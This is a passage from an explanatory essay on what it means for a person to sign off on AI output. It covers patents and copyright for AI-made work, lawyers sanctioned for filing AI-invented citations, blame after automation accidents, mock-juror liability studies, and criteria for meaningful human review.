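| Only trained or supervised the model | Not an inventor | Not an inventor, because she conceived no molecule |

An old safeguard has also lost much of its value. Courts test conception partly by asking whether the inventor can describe the invention in detail, since a person with only a vague hope could not. But a chemist who picks a molecule from an AI's list can copy the structure from her screen and describe it as fully as if she had designed it.

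Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* objects that the guidance ignores both the differences between AI models and how collaborative drug discovery is. If one chemist writes the prompts and another runs the tests, the Pannu factors apply again, and each chemist must have contributed significantly to the invention, though perhaps neither conceived it.

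In *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, Goldstein and Holman (2026) propose letting the owners of AI-made inventions apply for patents without naming an inventor. They argue that AI already invents or co-invents molecules, and that treating it as only a laboratory tool is a legal fiction. Their proposal would remove the reason to swear a doubtful oath about who the inventor was, but it would also grant monopolies on things no person had thought of. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what patents are for. A molecule may cost almost nothing to generate but still need years of expensive trials, which a company might not pay for if competitors could copy the result.

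### Britain, Germany and South Africa

Thaler filed the same application in many countries. Britain's Supreme Court rejected it in December 2023, holding that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to its output. The judges added that the outcome might have been different if he had said that he was the inventor and had used DABUS as a sophisticated tool. British applicants therefore have much the same reason as American ones to name a person as the inventor.

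In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor, but it accepted a form that named Thaler and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The chemist could probably use similar wording in Germany, so her employer could apply for a patent while openly recording the AI's role. South Africa, which did not examine the substance of applications, granted a patent in 2021 that named DABUS itself as the inventor. That approach does not carry over to the United States, where the USPTO refuses to let an application claim the earlier filing date of a foreign one whose sole named inventor is an AI.

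### Copyright and the user's prompts

Copyright arises automatically when a person writes or draws something, but the owner of an American work generally has to apply for registration before suing over it. Applicants certify that their statements are correct. Since 2023 the US Copyright Office has also required them to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount and to exclude it from their claim.

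Thaler was also candid about the machine's role when he applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He wrote that it was "Created autonomously by machine" and listed his Creativity Machine as the sole author and himself as the owner, according to Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*. The Copyright Office refused. In 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that a work created entirely by an autonomous AI cannot have copyright (Knobbe Martens, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, without comment (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*), which leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse its reasoning.

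The second part of the Copyright Office's report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, released in January 2025, addresses how much a person must do to count as an author. It concludes that with the systems then available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. A prompt conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect, and the system determines their expression. The same prompt can produce quite different pictures, so repeating it until a good one appears is more like rolling dice than drawing. People can still own what they contribute, such as a sketch that remains visible in the output, their own alterations, or a creative arrangement of generated images.

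Jason Allen is challenging this view in court. He says he used at least 624 prompts in the image generator Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register it because he would not exclude the parts Midjourney generated. Allen asked a federal court in Colorado for judgment without a trial on August 25, 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated January 16, 2026, opposed his request and asked for judgment in the government's favour. His case is a much better test than Thaler's because Allen claims to have directed the machine.

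The Copyright Office refused to register Thaler's and Allen's pictures because it knew how they had been made. It registered Kristina Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022 without knowing that the images came from Midjourney. When it learned this from the artist's social media posts, it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement. The original registration might have stood if Kashtanova had not posted about the images.

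The US patent office and the Copyright Office treat people who use AI very differently. The chemist who typed one request may own the patent on the resulting molecule, but the artist who typed 624 does not own the copyright in the picture. This is partly because copyright protects the particular way someone expresses an idea, while a patent protects the practical idea itself. The patent office also presumes that the named person is the inventor, whereas the Copyright Office asks applicants what the machine did.

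### Authors who must answer for a paper

Journal authorship rules focus more on accountability than on ownership. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many scientific journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or critically revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Since 2023 the committee has barred chatbots from being listed as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and review its output carefully.

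Academics put their names to other people's drafts long before chatbots. Documents from lawsuits over hormone drugs showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid a firm to prepare medical papers that appeared under professors' names. The New York Times counted 26 such papers in 2009. The authors' approval made the papers look independent when they were not. When AI writes the draft, the published paper occasionally contains evidence of it. In 2024 a chemistry journal published an article on batteries whose introduction opened with a chatbot's offer of "a possible introduction for your topic". Several authors, the reviewers and the editors had all let that sentence through, and the journal later retracted the article.

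Such traces reveal only the most careless cases, because anyone can delete a telltale sentence. They are a poor guide to how many authors approve AI drafts without checking them.

### 722 manuscripts and a proof checker

Mathematics may be the field where an author's word matters least, because a computer can verify a proof. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

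The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker. Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians state a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small, trusted program can check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as stated in the code is true. Nobody has to trust the author, and having a second mathematician recheck the steps would add almost nothing.

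A person can still vouch for what surrounds the proof:

- The statement in the code is the one that mathematicians care about. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 within the natural numbers gives 0, so a careless statement can be true for a trivial reason.
- The proof does not assume anything it was supposed to show.
- The written article describes the same theorem as the code.
- The result is new, and the paper credits earlier work.

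These checks take far less time than checking a proof. If 45% of the 722 papers have code, a specialist who spent an hour on each of those roughly 325 papers would need about eight working weeks. Somebody has to follow the argument in the other 397 or so, which would take one reader more than a year and a half at one working day per paper. In the withdrawn papers, a checker would have rejected any proof that depended on a wrong sign, unless the mistake was in the statement itself.

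The medical editors' rules fit this work badly. A person who typed one prompt and then carefully compared the Lean statement with the original problem could honestly answer for the result, but would hardly have made a substantial contribution to finding it. This checking is useful but does not justify authorship. A paper could name the person as a checker and list exactly what they compared, which would tell readers more than listing them as an author.

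### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Lawyers sign for a text without claiming to have discovered anything. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. According to *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026), until 1983 judges asked only whether the lawyer had acted in bad faith, and they rarely punished anyone. Since then they have generally asked whether the inquiry was reasonable, although some courts still look for bad faith when they raise the matter themselves.

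Language models sometimes invent court decisions, which has made it easier to see when lawyers sign filings without reading them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 after citing fictitious cases from ChatGPT and then defending them. An invented case is easier to confirm than a missed cancer or a wrongly refused loan, because anyone with a legal database can check whether the case exists.

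The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026) concerned briefs that Mike Sethi, an immigration lawyer in California, had signed for a family seeking asylum. Law graduates without licences wrote the legal arguments at his firm, and no licensed lawyer read the cases they cited. One brief relied on two decisions that did not exist and attributed quotations to real decisions that did not contain them. The government's lawyers did not point this out in their answer.

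Sethi's colleague William Rounds noticed the two invented cases while preparing for the hearing. The firm told the court they were typographical errors and offered *Udo v. Garland* in place of "Eduardo v. Garland". Udo had a different page number and did not support the argument. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded minutes later that it was possible. Both men later admitted they "do not normally vet citations" when reviewing drafts.

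In the judges' view, lawyers break the rules "at the point of signing and filing", whoever or whatever wrote the draft. The court did not object to the use of AI. Under a 2025 note to its rules, a signature attests that the signer has reviewed the filing and is responsible for its accuracy, and the court took this to include reading every authority cited. It did not matter that other cases might have supported the same points, or that the firm had banned AI. The family won its appeal but, as in the Reddy case, that did not make the certification true.

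The court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. It said the penalties were severe mainly because the lawyers had not been candid, and indicated that a prompt, honest correction might have led to lighter ones. For two years, everyone at the firm must also state under penalty of perjury whether they used AI and that the signer has personally reviewed each filing.

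### Counts and typical penalties

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps the main database of such cases. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, plus a few where the use of AI remained unconfirmed. The total grew from about 712 in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) to 2,184 by October 10, 2026. A separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases that month (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

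Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in a little over nine months of 2026, a daily rate more than double that of 2025.

Most of these lawyers paid nothing. Only 158 of the 587 entries record a sum of money above a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. The largest amount was $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that in June 2026 a Mississippi judge removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited invented authorities. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that on November 24 Ohio's highest court indefinitely suspended Arleesha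 Wilson, who had been dishonest about four invented cases and had neglected clients.

Even a judge's signature doesn't guarantee that the decisions cited in an order are real. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having relied on invented decisions in a Georgia murder case, *Payne v. State*. In May 2026 the state's supreme court threw out the trial court's order and suspended the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

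### Whether penalties have reduced unread signing

Rodriguez argues that sanctions have failed to deter lawyers, and the rising counts seem to support this. Fines in the cases he examined ranged from $250 to $7,500. Rule 11 also gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing after an opponent threatens a motion for sanctions, so they may avoid sanctions by deleting a fake case once the opponent finds it. Rodriguez would end that protection for invented authorities and make it easier to recover the cost of exposing them.

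A lawyer can save more by not reading the cases cited in a brief than the expected cost of a fine. Suppose a lawyer on a fixed fee values an hour at $300 and cites 20 cases that each take 15 minutes to read. Skipping the reading saves $1,500. A $3,000 fine would cancel that gain only if at least half of all briefs with unread citations drew one. Suspension and public embarrassment are stronger deterrents, and the legal writer Bryan Garner thinks a lawyer who has paid a sanction is unlikely to skip the checking again. That may be true, but lawyers who only read about the sanction may not be deterred.

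However, the counts cannot show that penalties have no effect. Lawyers use AI far more than they did in 2023, and a survey that Rodriguez cites found that 54% of lawyers at private American firms used it in 2025. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for. The share of AI-assisted briefs that nobody read could therefore have fallen while the number of cases rose. That share is unknown because no one knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers file, but a court could estimate it by checking the citations in a random sample of briefs.

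Some courts are adding a second certification. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's rules that requires lawyers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. This more specific promise may remind a hurried lawyer what to check, and it makes a false certification easier to prove. But a lawyer who signs briefs without reading them can also sign the certification without checking the citations.

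Invented cases may soon become rare for a different reason, since software can automatically check whether a citation exists, and their number would then fall even if lawyers read no more than before. The Ninth Circuit considers inaccuracies, where a real decision does not support what the brief claims, more dangerous in the long run. In a 2024 study, specialist legal AI tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. Finding these errors requires reading and understanding the case, and they resemble the rule errors that reviewers in the emissions experiment mostly missed.

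## Who is blamed when a signed output is wrong

A signature identifies one person to blame for an error, even though many signers have no easy way to catch one. A lawyer can look up a case to find out whether the AI invented it. But a radiologist may miss a tumour that the software also missed, and an officer may approve a school as a target because the military's own database lists it as a barracks.

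### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that after an accident involving an automated system, the operator can take the blame despite having had little control. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which is designed to crumple in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve stuck open and water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left a valve closed after a test two days earlier. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought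 there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error".

The operators made the accident worse, but Elish also describes earlier failures by three other parties. Each has a counterpart when someone signs off on an AI's output.

| Party | Its part in the accident | What its AI counterpart may avoid if blame stops at the signer |
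|---|---|---|
| Developer | Designed controls that misled the operators | Redesigning the product or paying for a defect |
| Deployer | Ignored a recurring blockage and cut corners on valve tests | Hiring more reviewers or giving them more time |
| Supervising agency | Neglected valve maintenance, according to one of its own officials | Admitting that the human approval it relied on does not work |

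A hospital facing a lawsuit may prefer to blame the software company rather than the employee who signed, since employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence. Money and personal blame can fall on different parties, as they did after the 2018 crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Uber had developed the driving software and employed the safety driver, and its software disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* recounts that Uber settled with Herzberg's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver, the only party to face criminal charges, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Police said that she had been streaming a television show, so she was at least partly to blame.

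A developer can also build this division of responsibility into a product. In 2015 Tesla proposed that drivers "sign off" on an automated lane change by using the turn signal.

Operators are not always blamed. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to technicians that it had delivered no dose. The story became public almost two years after the first overdose. By then investigators had traced the fault to the software, and the press blamed the machine. Elish expects operators to be blamed mostly right after a well-publicised accident, and when they seem to have had a chance to act. A signer nearly always seems to have had that chance. Her argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often blame is misplaced, and it concerns public perceptions rather than legal liability.

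### When nobody is liable, or the wrong person is

The law can misplace responsibility too. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, use "liability gap" for cases where liability under existing rules does not match moral responsibility. In the simplest gap, nobody is liable. Suppose an AI and a careful radiologist both miss a faint tumour. The hospital chose a well-tested product, and it performed as accurately as its developer had promised. Because nobody was careless and the product was not defective, the patient may have no one to sue.

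In another liability gap, the wrong person is liable, usually whoever was closest to the decision. An insurance reviewer with a few seconds per claim could be at fault for approving a bad refusal, even though a manager set the pace. Legal claims can also fail because several parties blame one another. Developers say they only built the tool, users say they used it as intended, and the injured person has to work out who is right. In other cases, more than one area of law could apply, and each party relies on the one that favours it.

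Requiring a signature guarantees that there is someone to sue or discipline, but not that this person could have prevented the harm. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcomes, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, will soon make it easier to sue developers. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the product was defective once the injured person shows that this is likely. This helps people harmed by a defective AI, but not those harmed because a reviewer had no time to check the output of an AI that wasn't defective.

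### What mock jurors decided

In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how jurors might assign blame by giving 1,334 American adults a short malpractice story. For 652 of them, the story was about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and for the other 682 it was about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of their story and asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. Answering "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

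| Version of the story | Sided with the patient: bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors learned that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were significantly more likely to blame the radiologist for missing the bleed when the AI had flagged it than when there was no AI. When the AI had missed it too, the difference from having no AI was small enough to be chance. Disclosing the error rates reduced blame by 24 percentage points if the AI had flagged the bleed and by 16 if it had not. For cancer, the reductions were only about 6 and 7 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 136 people per version.

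In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and become more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure well. But the 1% figure also helped the radiologist, even though it makes the AI sound very reliable. Jurors may have reasoned that the bleed must have been hard to see if such a good system missed it.

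In a second experiment by the same team, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, all 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who went to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received a drug that breaks up blood clots and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it before seeing the flag and again afterwards.

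After a single read, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (about 53%) after two reads. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after a single read, but these counts give a relative difference of 41%.

The two versions differed in both the number and the order of reads. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of the experiment, acknowledges that the difference in blame may have come from the radiologist giving an opinion before seeing the AI's. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single read may look like passive deference to the AI. That explanation is odd because the radiologist overruled the AI in both versions. Jurors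 may instead have seen two reads as more careful.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation did little to protect the radiologists in Pesapane's study when that recommendation was wrong. A hospital could therefore adopt this procedure and improve its position in court without catching many more of the AI's errors.

### Why a cautious signer agrees

These results give radiologists who worry about lawsuits a reason to agree with the AI. In the bleed story, 73% of jurors sided against a radiologist who had dismissed the AI's correct warning. Only 50% did when the AI had missed the bleed and the radiologist had agreed with it, so the radiologist fared no worse than one who missed the bleed without using AI.

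Suppose an AI flags 100 scans for bleeds, and a radiologist is 95% sure that each flag is false. Overruling the AI every time would leave about five bleeds untreated, and any of those patients might sue. Accepting every flag would send about 95 people for unnecessary tests, but few would have grounds for a lawsuit. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that "the cost of disagreeing with [the AI] is too high". When radiologists accept false flags, patients bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests, and everyone pays through higher healthcare costs.

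Accepting every flag may be the right policy for something as dangerous as a brain bleed. But if a radiologist would accept the flag no matter how the scan looked, the hospital gains nothing from having that radiologist assess the scan.

Fear of lawsuits gives radiologists a reason to accept an AI's alarms, but much less reason to accept its all-clears. A radiologist who reports a suspicious area that the AI did not flag risks only a false alarm. One who leaves it out to match the AI risks missing a real bleed, and half the jurors would still side with the patient. Fear of lawsuits therefore cannot easily explain why readers in the Nottingham study found fewer of the cancers that the software had missed.

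Other signers may be blamed whatever they decide. Htin describes social workers who use software to assess families or applicants for housing benefits. The public blames them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for discrimination if they follow it and it discriminates.

### From mock jurors to real cases

Mock jurors read a short account of a case and answer one question, while real jurors hear experts from both sides and reach a verdict together. AJMC (2026) cautions that the *Nature Health* experiment cannot predict real outcomes. A defence lawyer would also have good reason to mention an AI's false alarms. When mock jurors knew that half the AI's flags were wrong, they no longer placed extra blame on the radiologist for missing the bleed. Neither experiment tested an AI whose flags were usually right, and disclosing that kind of AI's error rate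 might hurt the radiologist.

Most malpractice claims settle privately and never reach a jury, so it is hard to check the experiments against real cases. The incentive remains, though, because lawyers decide what to offer partly by predicting what a jury would do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor on the research team, thinks results like these could inform decisions about whether to settle. Radiologists may also respond to the fear of a lawsuit even if one is unlikely. *Radiologist burnout* cites a Society of Breast Imaging survey in which over 52% of respondents named this fear as a source of stress.

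Jurors can hold a dismissed AI flag against a radiologist only if they find out about it. Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, which gives patients' lawyers evidence. A hospital that deleted the findings could protect its radiologists from this penalty, but would lose the data needed to measure how often they wrongly overrule the AI.

An experiment on cancer treatment shows that agreeing is not always the safest course. For Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians each judged one version of a story about a patient with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants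 rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The researchers included physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts rather than juries. These are the average ratings from the Americans:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended that dose | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

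Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that doctors who accepted unusual advice (5.16) and those who rejected it (5.03) received similar ratings. A doctor who thinks an AI's suggestion is strange can therefore give the standard treatment without looking less reasonable. But those who rejected the unusual advice also gained credit for giving the standard dose. For either dose, ratings were about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported it. Doctors who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care received the lowest ratings.

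The German physicians also rated the unusual dose as significantly more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, likewise found that following standard care and following the AI's advice each made participants judge the physician less liable.

Nobody has shown that these incentives change what radiologists sign. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who used software to detect brain bleeds, and only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. This is evidence that radiologists don't trust the software blindly, but a radiologist who distrusts a flag may still order another scan for fear of the consequences.

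### Whether signers feel responsible

Lawmakers often want a person to approve decisions because someone who feels responsible should take more care. But software that helps the person decide can weaken that feeling. In *Don't blame me* (2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI left all six available or disabled the ones it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last round, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

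Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash, and felt they had contributed less to it, than those with two, four or six. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The number of options did not change how responsible participants thought the AI's developer was. The abstract reports no change in their views of the AI's responsibility either, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

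The group with one option resembles someone who can only approve or reject a recommendation. These participants decided faster and made the best decisions, but they could hardly choose a wrong action because the AI always left a correct one available in the first nine rounds. Across all groups, people rejected every available action in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. The experiment does not show whether participants would have caught an AI that recommended the wrong action.

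If real signers react the same way, those with the least choice will feel the least responsible, even though their signatures may carry full legal responsibility. A company could make them feel more responsible by adding a second option that nobody sensible would pick. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which would make people feel responsible without giving them real control. But their participants were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and a professional who could lose a licence may feel responsible however few options they have.

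### Why courts rarely question an official who signed

American courts can require a government official to consider the evidence before signing a decision, but they often will not let anyone ask whether the official did so. The rule comes from a long dispute over livestock sales in Kansas City. A 1921 law allowed the Secretary of Agriculture to set the rates that selling agents charged, but only after a "full hearing". In 1933 the Secretary signed an order that cut their rates and stated that he had given "careful consideration" to the entire record. The agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence and had only consulted his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral arguments but did not make the decision.

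In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that livestock market agents must have a chance to prove that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their rates without considering the evidence himself. "The one who decides must hear," the Court wrote. Assistants could gather and analyse evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it himself. His own statement that he had done so was not conclusive, because otherwise officials could meet the law's conditions "by mere assertion". Two years later, the Court struck down the Secretary's rate order because the agents had not received a fair hearing.

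The Secretary issued a new order in 1939, which the agents also challenged. At the trial, their lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. His answers suggested that he had worked much as a judge would. But in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court held that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may question judges about how they reached a decision, and the justices thought officials who decide similar cases deserved the same respect.

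Without this protection, anyone who lost a case could question the official in court about how they reached the decision, and senior officials would spend much of their time testifying. But the protection also leaves people with a right they can seldom enforce. Suppose an official ends someone's disability benefits on the recommendation of software. If the law requires a hearing, that person can insist that the official consider the evidence, but usually cannot ask whether the official opened the file.

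Courts generally may not question officials about how they reached a decision, but the Supreme Court allowed two exceptions in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). A court may question officials if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, or if they left no formal findings that explain the decision. The first exception is hard to use because the challenger needs evidence of misconduct before the questioning that might uncover it. Officials can easily avoid the second because software can draft detailed findings for someone who has read nothing.

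Private signers have no such protection, so a homeowner's lawyer could expose robo-signing at GMAC by questioning an employee. In a case against a government agency, a log showing 300 approvals in five minutes could expose the same practice without anyone asking the official what they were thinking. But courts normally judge an agency's decision on a record the agency compiles, and that record may not include the log.

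## How to test whether a sign-off is real

To test whether a review was real, an outsider can find out whether the signers were able to check the AI's output and measure what happened when a wrong output reached them. A record that someone opened the file is not enough, even with the signer's own word.

### Five conditions for real review

A person can review an AI's output properly only if:

- they have evidence, besides the output itself, that could reveal a mistake;
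- they have enough time to examine it;
- they are competent to judge both the case and the system;
- they have the authority to refuse, and a refusal changes what happens;
- refusing brings no penalty, such as lost pay or a bad appraisal.

A brave reviewer may refuse to sign despite a penalty, but the other four conditions are almost always necessary. Even when all five hold, reviewers may approve everything out of habit, so showing that a sign-off is a formality is easier than showing that it is real.

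Regulators and researchers have drawn up similar lists of criteria for real oversight. Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, sets five criteria for meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). *Human review*, part of an ICO audit toolkit, adds advice on workloads and record-keeping. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

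| Condition | ICO | EDPS | Dagstuhl framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Reviewers take the relevant data and factors into account | Reviewers have the information they need to evaluate a decision | Warning signs are available, and overseers notice and interpret them correctly |
| Time | Not among the five criteria, but the toolkit asks for a manageable caseload | Enough time for the particular task | Enough time to notice a problem and act on it |
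| Competence | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Expertise in the field, and training that includes examples of the system failing | Skills, expertise and an accurate grasp of the situation |
| Authority | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | A working override and the freedom to use it | Permission to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible |
| No penalty | Not among the five criteria, but the toolkit asks for independent reviewers | No fear of consequences for overriding | Economic and reputational costs count as obstacles to intervening |

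The three differ more in what they count as success. The ICO wants a person to apply its criteria to every decision before it takes effect. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The EDPS is closer to their view, since it calls oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions.

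A reviewer who carefully studies every file but never finds a mistake could meet the ICO's criteria and fail the Dagstuhl test. A supervisor who reads no individual files but shuts down a faulty system could pass the Dagstuhl test without meeting the ICO's criteria. The ICO's approach suits a law that depends on whether a person took part in a decision. The Dagstuhl test is harder to apply, but it is better for judging whether the signature protects people. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance with oversight rules is difficult to test.

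In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### When employers believe their own sign-offs

Organisations can be wrong about how much their reviewers decide. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers it dealt with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. The evidence indicated that the software was making some decisions alone.

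In the ICO's case study, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A green candidate in the same round may have had a thorough review.

An auditor who averaged review time across all candidates could miss this. If the manager spent ten minutes on each of 20 green candidates and three seconds on each of 180 red ones, the average would be just over a minute. It is better to measure review time separately for each kind of output, especially refusals.

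### What an auditor, a court and an applicant can find out

Outsiders have different powers, so they need different ways of checking the five conditions.

| Condition | An auditor can | A court can | The person affected can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Look for known errors using only what is on the reviewer's screen | Order the organisation to produce what the reviewer saw | Request their data and see whether it contradicts the decision |
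| Time | Divide the hours worked by the number of cases | Compare timestamps with the length of the file | Ask when someone opened the case and when they decided it |
| Competence | Give reviewers test cases with known answers | Question the reviewer about the case, where the law allows it | Ask what training the reviewer had |
| Authority | Enter a refusal in a test case and follow it to the end | Examine manuals and earlier refusals | Report an obvious mistake and see whether anyone can correct it |
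| No penalty | Compare the pay and appraisals of people who refuse often and seldom | Order the release of emails about targets and hear staff testify | Find out very little, unless an employee speaks out |

The auditor's test of authority matters because software can ask for a person's answer and then ignore it. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use the mathematics of computation to define a query to a human as "real" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outcomes. They don't count the power to stop the process, and they call it "trivial monitoring" when a person can only let the machine proceed or halt it, though they accept that halting it can be crucial for safety. They also warn that it is hard to prove a human's role is not a facade, since the software might ignore or even invert the answers. Following a few test refusals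 through to the final letter or payment would reveal crude cases of this.

Managers can also take away authority that the software gives reviewers. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who tested only the override button would have missed this pressure. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, staff had targets for the number of notices and processed many without proper review. Knowing about those targets would help an auditor judge the reviews, but no individual debt notice recorded them.

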